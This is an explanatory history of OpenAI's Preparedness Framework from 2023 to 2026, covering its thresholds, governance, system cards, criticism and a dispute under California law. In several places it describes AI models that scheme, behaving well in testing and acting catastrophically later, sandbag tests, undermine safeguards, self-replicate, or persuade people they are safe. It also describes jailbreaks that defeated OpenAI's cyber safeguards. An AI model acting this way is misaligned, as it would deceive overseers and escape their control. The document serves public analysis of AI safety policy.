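# OpenAI's promised Risk-Informed Development Policy and the Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

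## The promise of October 2023 and the first framework, published that December

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing whether its most capable AI models could help cause a catastrophe, and for deciding what to do if the results suggest that they could. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI promised the policy in October 2023 under another name, the Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP). It published a beta version on 18 December 2023 and replaced that version in April 2025. Publishing such a document doesn't guarantee that its rules are strong or that the company will follow them, so the quality of the text and OpenAI's conduct under it need separate judgements.

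### The request from the UK government

OpenAI made the promise in preparation for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Technology Secretary had asked leading AI companies for their safety policies in September, according to the UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, including model testing, responsible capability scaling and security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

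A company that practises responsible capability scaling decides in advance which risks it will watch for, whom it will tell if it finds them, and how dangerous a model must become before the company slows or pauses its work. In a longer paper of the same title, the UK government broke the idea into seven practices:

- assess risks before building or releasing a model;
- fix thresholds of unacceptable risk;
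- commit to particular safeguards at each threshold;
- fit those safeguards to each stage of development and release;
- prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready;
- share the details with governments and other companies;
- accept internal accountability and outside checks.

The paper's advice on thresholds was fairly demanding, though not compulsory. It recommended tests so specific that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also suggested setting some thresholds low, so that a company would act before a model became dangerous.

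ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR, had published the idea only weeks earlier. Its *Responsible scaling practices* proposed Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs). An RSP states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or scaling up models until those protections improve. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals had also helped OpenAI's rival Anthropic write an RSP, which Anthropic released a few days before the proposal appeared in September 2023. The approach spread, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later covered twelve companies with such policies.

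### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's answer to the UK request is dated 26 October 2023. OpenAI (2023) called it *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, and on the same day OpenAI announced the coming policy in a blog post. Between them the two documents contain four undertakings:

- OpenAI would develop rigorous tests of what its frontier models can do, and would monitor them. It planned to track cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help.
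- It would create a "spectrum" of protective actions against catastrophic outcomes.
- It would establish a governance structure, with accountability and oversight across the whole development process.
- It would build a new team, Preparedness, under Aleksander Mądry, to test and forecast these risks and to write and maintain the policy.

OpenAI gave no publication date and no thresholds, and it did not say what would make it pause. In *AI Safety Policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues marked the company down on responsible capability scaling because the RDP was not yet out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, welcomed the emphasis on catastrophe but objected that the text committed OpenAI to nothing. His objection seems right for October, when OpenAI had promised only to write a policy.

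OpenAI also explained why it would not call the policy a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A model's capability can jump without much increase in scale, for example when researchers find a better algorithm, and OpenAI wanted the policy to apply whatever the source of the improvement. Others disliked the label for different reasons. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that it presupposes that scaling responsibly is possible and that AI companies should scale by default. The disagreement was about the label more than the design. The Federation of American Scientists judged the Preparedness Framework structurally similar to the ARC Evals outline, and in 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledged drawing on the RSP proposal.

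### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI already shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor and partner. The board had to approve any model above a certain capability threshold before either company could deploy it. Microsoft, in its own submission to the summit, dated the board's processes to 2021 and described how a review worked. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Their teams recorded in writing the risks they had identified, measured and managed, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate, and the board examined this record.

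OpenAI said that GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify and that the company would use the lessons in designing the new policy. The board covered decisions to deploy a model but not the earlier decision to train one, a large gap that OpenAI itself pointed out. The RDP was supposed to cover development too. But OpenAI did not mention the board in the December beta, so it was unclear how its new release rules would apply to a model that Microsoft wanted to deploy.

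### How the name changed

In its blog post of 26 October, OpenAI promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy (RDP)". The copy of the summit document in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the same date but uses "Preparedness Framework" throughout, even in the sentence about avoiding the name Responsible Scaling Policy.

The archived wording differs from the original. On 31 October 2023, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the same sentence from OpenAI's submission with the policy named as "a Risk-Informed Development Policy". Microsoft also used the RDP name in its submission, and the passages Mowshowitz copied have "RDP" where the AGORA text has "Preparedness Framework". The summit document therefore changed after 31 October, but none of these sources dates or explains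 the edit.

OpenAI had adopted the new name before it published the policy. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum on 6 December, said that the company was "currently developing our Preparedness Framework". It listed five elements: risk evaluations, a search for unknown risks, safety baselines, the Preparedness team's work and an internal advisory body. The beta, published twelve days later, has the same five. The RDP and the Preparedness Framework are thus the same policy, which OpenAI published less than two months after promising it.

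### What the beta measured

OpenAI released the beta a month after its board fired and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. On launch day the Preparedness team had four members, including Mądry, who hoped to expand it to 15 to 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) deals only with catastrophic risk, which a footnote defines as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". Human extinction falls under the definition, but so do much smaller disasters. OpenAI picked four kinds of dangerous capability to measure, the Tracked Categories, and graded each one Low, Medium, High or Critical. Low means roughly that a model adds little to what people can already do with a search engine or a textbook. The upper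 three levels, in condensed form, were these:

| Tracked Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by saving more than half their time | Builds high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or invents and executes new attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal |
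| CBRN | Gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or someone with basic training to create a known one | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone to create a known one, or completes the whole engineering process itself |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
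| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in simple settings | Completes open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research with no human involved |

OpenAI called its levels and thresholds "speculative" and expected to revise them.

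Each model was to get two scores per category, one before safeguards (which OpenAI then called "mitigations") and one after. For the first score, the Preparedness team would look for the worst the model could do, using its best prompts and versions of the model fine-tuned, or trained further, for the misuse in question. For the second, the team would run the same tests on the protected model and again look for the worst case. The gap between the two scores measures how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

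OpenAI was to test its models before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. At a minimum, it would run new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for gains in efficiency, so OpenAI could have to run new tests even if it bought no new chips. This fits the company's stated reason for avoiding the word "scaling". Anthropic had committed to testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

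OpenAI admitted that its four categories were almost certainly incomplete. The Preparedness team had to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", argue for new categories as they emerged, and give unknown risks their own line on the scorecard where it recorded results. The search also drew on a public contest, in which OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best accounts of plausible catastrophic misuse. It received hundreds of entries, about 70% of which stressed that the models could make malicious actors more persuasive.

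### The three bars

The scores had consequences, which OpenAI called safety baselines. Because a rise in any single category was enough to set them off, the rules come down to a model's worst score across the categories:

- If the worst score before safeguards is High or Critical, OpenAI must harden its security so that outsiders cannot steal the model or get round its controls.
- If the worst score after safeguards is above Medium, OpenAI may not deploy the model.
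- If the worst score after safeguards is Critical, OpenAI may not develop the model further, except to make it safer.

The requirements also applied to forecasts, so if OpenAI expected a model to reach High or Critical, it had to have the relevant protections in place by the time the model did. For a model rated Critical before safeguards were applied, the company also required dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

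OpenAI defined deployment as release "for external impact", so the framework's restriction on deployment did not clearly cover a model that only its own staff used. OpenAI also counted limiting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so a model's risk rating could in principle drop from High to Medium because fewer people had access to it, even if its abilities were unchanged.

### Who decided

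The Preparedness team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's leadership and the board of directors. The SAG, whose members came from across the company, weighed the evidence, and its chair forwarded a recommendation to the leadership. The chief executive or a designee then made the decision, which the board could reverse. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG for a fast-track review.

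Most of the power in this arrangement lay with the chief executive. The leadership appointed the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board, and could make decisions without the SAG. OpenAI specified that the group had no power to "filibuster". The only formal check on the leadership inside the company was the board's right to reverse its decisions. OpenAI promised audits by qualified independent parties, but left it to the SAG to set their frequency or to the leadership or board to request them. It also promised safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year.

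### A worked example

Suppose the Preparedness team is testing a newly trained OpenAI model for cybersecurity risk, in a scenario adapted from OpenAI's persuasion example in the beta framework. With hacking tools attached and no safeguards, a specially tuned version of the model breaks into well-defended systems and writes working exploits without human help. Its risk level is High rather than Critical because it cannot do this across all software and cannot plan and execute a new kind of attack from a general goal.

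The team changes the scorecard and puts the evidence in its monthly report. The SAG chair accepts it. OpenAI must now protect the model against theft by anyone likely to want it, presumably including criminal hackers and foreign intelligence services, and cannot deploy the model as it stands. Training can continue, since only a Critical score after safeguards would stop it.

The Preparedness team and its colleagues then propose safeguards. They might train the model to refuse requests for exploits, remove hacking material from its training data, or limit access to vetted security firms. The SAG agrees, the chief executive approves the plan, and the board, which has seen all the paperwork, does not overrule it. The team repeats its tests and finds that the protected model no longer produces exploits by itself but still cuts the time a skilled attacker needs for some tasks by more than half,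 which makes its score Medium. If that result holds through the rest of development, and through an outside audit if someone has requested one, OpenAI may release the model. The extra security has to stay because it depends on the score before safeguards, which is still High.

Almost everything here depends on the second round of tests. If the team misses a way past the refusals and users find it, those users will have access to a High-risk model.

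### First reactions

On the day of the release, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), who follows AI companies' safety policies, called it "a good day for AI safety". He liked the basic design, in which a company announces in advance how it will respond to particular test results. A day later, after looking more closely at the definitions of High and Critical, he took back most of the praise. He thought the thresholds were so high that a system could plausibly kill everyone without being Critical in any category. He wrote that this would be a fatal flaw in such a policy, although he still preferred the framework to nothing.

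Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, reached a similar view by going through the categories one at a time. He was happy the framework existed and said it had exceeded his expectations. But the Critical level in cybersecurity required a model to find exploits across "all software projects", and he wanted to replace "all" with a majority or even a substantial percentage. As written, a model that could break into most of the world's software might score only High, and OpenAI could go on developing it. He also thought High and Critical were often so close together that there would be little time to react between them. OpenAI's promise to act on forecasts partly addresses this worry, but only if the forecasts are good. OpenAI did not adopt the UK government's more cautious suggestion of a lower threshold that triggers action early.

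Mowshowitz objected most sharply to the rule on further development, which let OpenAI keep working on a model with Critical abilities as long as safeguards brought its score down to High. He argued that nobody knows whether training such a model is safe, and that a model that reaches Critical at any point, even during training, is already too dangerous. He wanted OpenAI to stop when more development might produce a Critical model. The disagreement is about how far to trust safeguards on a system that may be able to escape or win people over. OpenAI's own definition of Critical autonomy includes a model that can get past the company's security, so ordinary safeguards seem unlikely to be enough in that case.

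He welcomed the board's right to reverse decisions, since it gave directors an option short of firing the chief executive. But he thought the framework also needed a veto, because a decision to go ahead required no more agreement than a decision to stop. He compared this with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against flying but could not prevent it. He wanted a risky release to require approval from the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board.

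Mowshowitz also worried that OpenAI could treat the thresholds as a formality, adjusting a model until it scored just below High. The beta offered little protection against that, because it did not commit OpenAI to particular tests. Its sample scorecard was only an illustration, with "X%" in place of results, and fell well short of the specific, testable thresholds in the UK paper. Mowshowitz wanted to see a real scorecard for GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. He guessed that it would rate Medium for cybersecurity, Low for persuasion and autonomy, and somewhere between Low and Medium for CBRN, where he did not have enough information to say.

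## Releases under the beta and the rewrite of April 2025

### GPT-4o and o1

The first real scorecard was for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. At launch the company said only that the model scored no higher than Medium in any category. It published the ratings on 8 August with its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a document describing the model's safety tests and their results. OpenAI reported that the SAG had recommended borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else, which made GPT-4o Medium overall.

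The three-month wait broke no clear rule, though it was reasonable to expect the scorecard sooner. In the beta, OpenAI described the scorecard as a section of the framework that would give its current risk assessments, which suggests that it would be public. But OpenAI set no deadline, and it expressly promised access to reports and decisions only to its board and staff.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed GPT-4o's evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety staff had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, who had sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

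A member of the Preparedness team told the paper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed". The team had done dry runs beforehand. In April it had agreed with the leadership that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team warned the SAG that there would be little time to study the results.

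None of this shows a breach. OpenAI had set no minimum length for tests, and the team finished them before the release. But the SAG was supposed to weigh the evidence, which is hard to do well when it arrives at the last minute.

OpenAI's commitment to test fine-tuned models is a stronger candidate for a breach, though it attracted less attention. In the beta, OpenAI said it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". Stein-Perlman, in his post *GPT-4o system card*, saw no mention of such fine-tuning in the August card. The card does mention "custom training where relevant", which could cover almost anything. In April 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he said that OpenAI had ignored this commitment and the one on independent audits. The audit commitment is hard to break formally, because OpenAI had left the frequency of audits to the SAG.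 The fine-tuning commitment allowed no such discretion, and OpenAI's published results don't show that the company kept it.

In December 2024, OpenAI published a system card for o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes had also tested o1, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. This testing gave OpenAI some outside scrutiny, though it isn't the same as an audit of the company's own scorecard.

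### Deep research

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025, according to the chronology in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. It released the tool, which browses the web for many minutes and writes a report, without a system card. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use the tool.

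When Mowshowitz asked why, OpenAI sent him a statement, which he published in *We're in Deep Research*. OpenAI said it had run its preparedness tests and rated the model Medium, and that it would publish a system card when it opened the tool to the cheaper Plus plan. It published the card on 25 February, the day Willison (2025) noted that Plus users were getting access.

OpenAI therefore kept its specific promise about the card. It didn't break the beta either, since the beta allowed a Medium model to be deployed and had no rule about when to publish a card. Mowshowitz's complaint was about the commitments OpenAI had made to the White House and at the Seoul AI summit to publish safety information for significant public releases. He thought the launch went strongly against their spirit, because anyone willing to pay $200 could use the model. That seems right, since a high price limits the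 number of users but does little to keep out a determined attacker.

The contents of the card make the three-week gap look worse. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated the model Medium in all four categories, the first time the company had rated a model Medium for cybersecurity. Several biology tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would be rated High. OpenAI expected its models to reach that level soon.

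### Shorter tests and GPT-4.1

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had cut its testing again. Eight people said staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relayed that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had days for o3.

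In the new framework, published four days later, OpenAI made its own case for faster testing. It said it could now improve models more often and with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace and slower expert studies to check them. The beta had no minimum testing time for OpenAI to violate, but the report suggests that the company hadn't given its testers the extra time it promised after GPT-4o.

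OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. The company said the model was not a frontier model, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). A spokesperson also referred CyberScoop to the new framework, according to *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing on OpenAI’s newest model release*. That framework covers only deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address.

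The problem with that answer is that the beta was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, a day before the date on the new framework. Under the beta, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored Medium or below, with no exception for models behind the frontier. GPT-4.1 may well have met that limit, but without a card, outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had scored it at all. The beta did not require a card for every model, so the missing card disappointed expectations but did not prove a breach.

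SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found in its own tests that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. But the tests used a financial-advice chatbot, so the result has little bearing on catastrophic risk.

### What OpenAI now tracks

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from the expectation that the company's models would soon be capable of severe harm in the tracked areas. OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been safe to deploy in those areas because they weren't that capable, and that safety would soon depend on safeguards instead.

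In the beta OpenAI had looked for a minimal set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. In version 2 it tracks a risk only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the relevant capability closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
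- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Three Tracked Categories passed:

| Tracked Category | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat itself | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
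| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and executes new attacks from a general goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
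| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | Security controls |

At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development in all three categories until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

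The rewrite changed some of the thresholds. The Critical level for cybersecurity now refers to "many" critical systems instead of "all software projects", the beta wording that Mowshowitz had objected to in 2023. He thought the new definitions for biology and chemistry were stronger and more sensible, but OpenAI also removed two triggers there. A model is no longer rated High for helping an expert create a new but less dangerous threat, or Critical for helping anyone create a known threat.

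In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz was more worried about self-improvement. A model that produced a new generation every four weeks for several months would have gone through at least three generations before OpenAI could confirm that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI includes a superhuman research agent as an earlier warning, but Mowshowitz considered that bar far too high as well.

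OpenAI put five other capabilities into new Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. It promised to study these and develop tests, but gave them no High or Critical thresholds. The beta rated a model Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, but in version 2 that ability alone triggers nothing. OpenAI explained that the threat models were not yet mature. Mowshowitz answered that autonomy was advancing quickly and that OpenAI should track it now, using qualitative judgement if necessary. He didn't mind the change for nuclear risk, which OpenAI can't fully study without classified information.

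### Persuasion and unknown risks

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely, although it was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above Low. OpenAI said the risk didn't fit its criteria and that many of the solutions had to come from society as a whole. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Two months earlier, in the deep research card, it had said that its tests missed much of the real problem, such as how people personalise and distribute persuasive content and how often a target sees it.

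That argument supports better tests more strongly than it supports removing the category. Mowshowitz thought the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion was the only technical ground for exclusion, and that it failed for the most dangerous cases. People influenced by a highly persuasive AI might not want to undo the harm, and the AI could persuade them that it wasn't dangerous. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

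Other safety researchers disagreed. One told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it was reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service because the risk is vague and hard to test before release. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal was right, though he remained somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive.

The two bloggers also disagreed about the beta's line for "unknown unknowns", which OpenAI deleted. Mowshowitz valued the line because it made OpenAI consider dangers it had not yet identified. Under version 2, the company can revise the framework once it discovers such dangers, which may be too late. Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI deleted the line. He said it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

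### From scores to safeguards

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying that they had played no operational role. This is mostly true, since nothing happened when a model moved from Low to Medium. But the public could use the levels to compare a model with earlier ones. In the first system card under version 2, OpenAI's account of the SAG's finding said only that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High in any category.

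The larger change is in what OpenAI must show before it releases a High model. Under the beta, OpenAI repeated its capability tests with safeguards in place, and the model had to score Medium or below. OpenAI now calls that method "flawed". Stein-Perlman likewise objected that a safeguard usually works when a tester simply asks for something dangerous, but users can get round it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's refusals. Under version 2, OpenAI must assess each safeguard separately and decide whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

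The hacking model from the earlier worked example would now go through these steps:

1. Automated tests suggest that it may have reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI puts the results in a Capabilities Report, and the SAG decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether it needs a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts.
2. If the model is High, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
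3. For each way a hacker could misuse the model, OpenAI has to support at least one of three claims: the hacker can't get the model to help, monitoring will stop the attack in time, or only trustworthy people have access.
4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.

The beta already allowed OpenAI to release High models if safeguards brought the score down to Medium, though Goldman and Kahn presented such releases as new. The rewrite mainly changed the standard of proof. The beta defined Medium, if only roughly, while OpenAI gives no number or level of confidence for version 2's "sufficiently minimize". Stein-Perlman called version 2 "clearly better" in structure for connecting tests with safeguards, but thought it wasn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. He similarly criticized the biology threshold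 for not specifying whether a model must help nearly all novices or only one in ten thousand.

Stein-Perlman was most critical of the safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI suggests it could rely partly on a model's good behaviour in tests and past deployments. He objected that a scheming model could behave well in testing and take a catastrophic action only rarely, after release. He also found it unclear whether a High cybersecurity rating is enough to require these safeguards or whether the model must also have long-range autonomy, a question that was later disputed.

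OpenAI has not yet said what safeguards would be adequate for Critical models. It explained that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. The instruction to halt is clear, but OpenAI would have to write the conditions for restarting when it may be under the most pressure to continue. Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at that level.

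### Tests and promises that OpenAI dropped

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. The rewritten framework supports his claim except where OpenAI releases a model's weights, in which case it gives fine-tuning as an example of what OpenAI should do for its tests. OpenAI still promises to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available tools. In the change log, OpenAI describes the new approach as "more detail" and doesn't mention removing a commitment.

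Adler wrote on X that people could reasonably disagree about the need for such tests, and that removing the promise was better than keeping it and not following it. He criticized OpenAI for not being open about the removal.

The change log also doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped the rule requiring new tests whenever effective compute more than doubles. OpenAI now chooses when to test a model during development, if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. Similarly, OpenAI had promised that independent parties "will" audit the scorecard, but now promises to work with outside evaluators if they are available and it thinks a deployment warrants it. Stein-Perlman called this weaker but more honest. OpenAI did announce that it was giving less priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards.

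Version 2 widened the scope in one respect, by covering important AI agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of AI capability. The beta's release rule had not clearly applied to such agents.

### Who decides

The chief executive or a designee still makes the final decision, which now explicitly includes accepting any risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's leadership still appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and can act without it, but the company removed the beta's statement that it would consult the board on those appointments.

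The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in May 2024, is responsible for oversight. It can review decisions, demand reports and delay a release, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI dropped its promise to send the board documentation without waiting for a request. In the beta, OpenAI said reports and decisions would be visible within the company, with redactions where needed. Now it offers staff only a summary of test results and SAG recommendations, on request and with limits for highly sensitive information.

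Mowshowitz repeated his call for more vetoes. He summarized the arrangement as "It's Sam Altman's call" and doubted that the board's power would mean much in practice, given what happened when directors fired Altman in 2023.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The most contested addition was a section on marginal risk, the extra danger that OpenAI's model adds to what is already in the world. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

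- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere without them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus both saw a race to the bottom, and Marcus took the clause to mean that none of OpenAI's safety promises was fixed. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but it applies only if the rival lacks comparable safeguards, and OpenAI may lower its own only under the three conditions.

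Stein-Perlman, usually a harsh critic, approved of the section. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rival, but he preferred a public admission to silence. Mowshowitz also saw some sense in it, and wanted OpenAI to name the rival and have a trusted third party compare the two companies' safeguards. Otherwise each company could call the other reckless.

However, OpenAI may not always have to make the public admission. In version 2, it also tells the SAG to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's unsafe release could therefore lead the SAG to find OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient in an ordinary review, and the company would have no formal change to its requirements to announce.

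## High and Critical models under the revised framework, to December 2026

### The first High models

In February 2025 OpenAI had predicted that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. Five months later it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for a user and was the first system OpenAI rated High for biological capability. It gave the same rating to the GPT-5 models that followed, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

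OpenAI usually says that it is "treating" a model as High, meaning that it can't rule out the capability. The biology rating was still a precaution more than a year later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model passed the warning level on three of four biology tests, but that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. This precaution is a sensible way to use a vague threshold, since the safeguards take effect before anyone has proof of the danger. But a High rating gives the public less information about what a model can do than it seems to.

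OpenAI's models took longer to reach High in cybersecurity. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI rated the November model below High but expected to cross the threshold soon.

It did so on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI used three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications with known flaws, and multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three, and completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI regarded passing as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks had no active defences. Irregular, a security company, ran a harder test of long attacks,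 in which the model solved nothing. Sam Altman described the model less cautiously than the system card did, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI now had to decide whether its safeguards against hackers "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the standard it had introduced in version 2. Testers hired to defeat one of the main safeguards found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, arguing that such jailbreaks were hard to find and that anyone who used one would risk detection and a ban.

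OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, because a hacker has to get past several safeguards and the testers concentrated on one. But it is hard to say what result would have led it to the opposite one. Under the beta framework, the protected model had to score Medium or below, and a jailbreak this effective could have counted against the model.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. Violations can lead to fines in the millions of dollars,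 according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

The dispute is about one row of a table in version 2. In the column of required safeguards, OpenAI lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. In the column describing the risk, it says that models able to bypass its controls could undermine its handling of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

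OpenAI says the requirement for misalignment safeguards applies only when the condition in the risk column is met. It found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so on its reading the model did not need those safeguards. In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the requirement's wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

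Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI's reading has some support, since version 2 elsewhere names a misalignment safeguards report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a High model. But an appendix lists "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims OpenAI can use to *meet* the misalignment standard. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement, OpenAI would have had little reason to include it there. The more natural reading is that OpenAI had to make a case for its safeguards, and could have argued as part of it that the model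 wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous.

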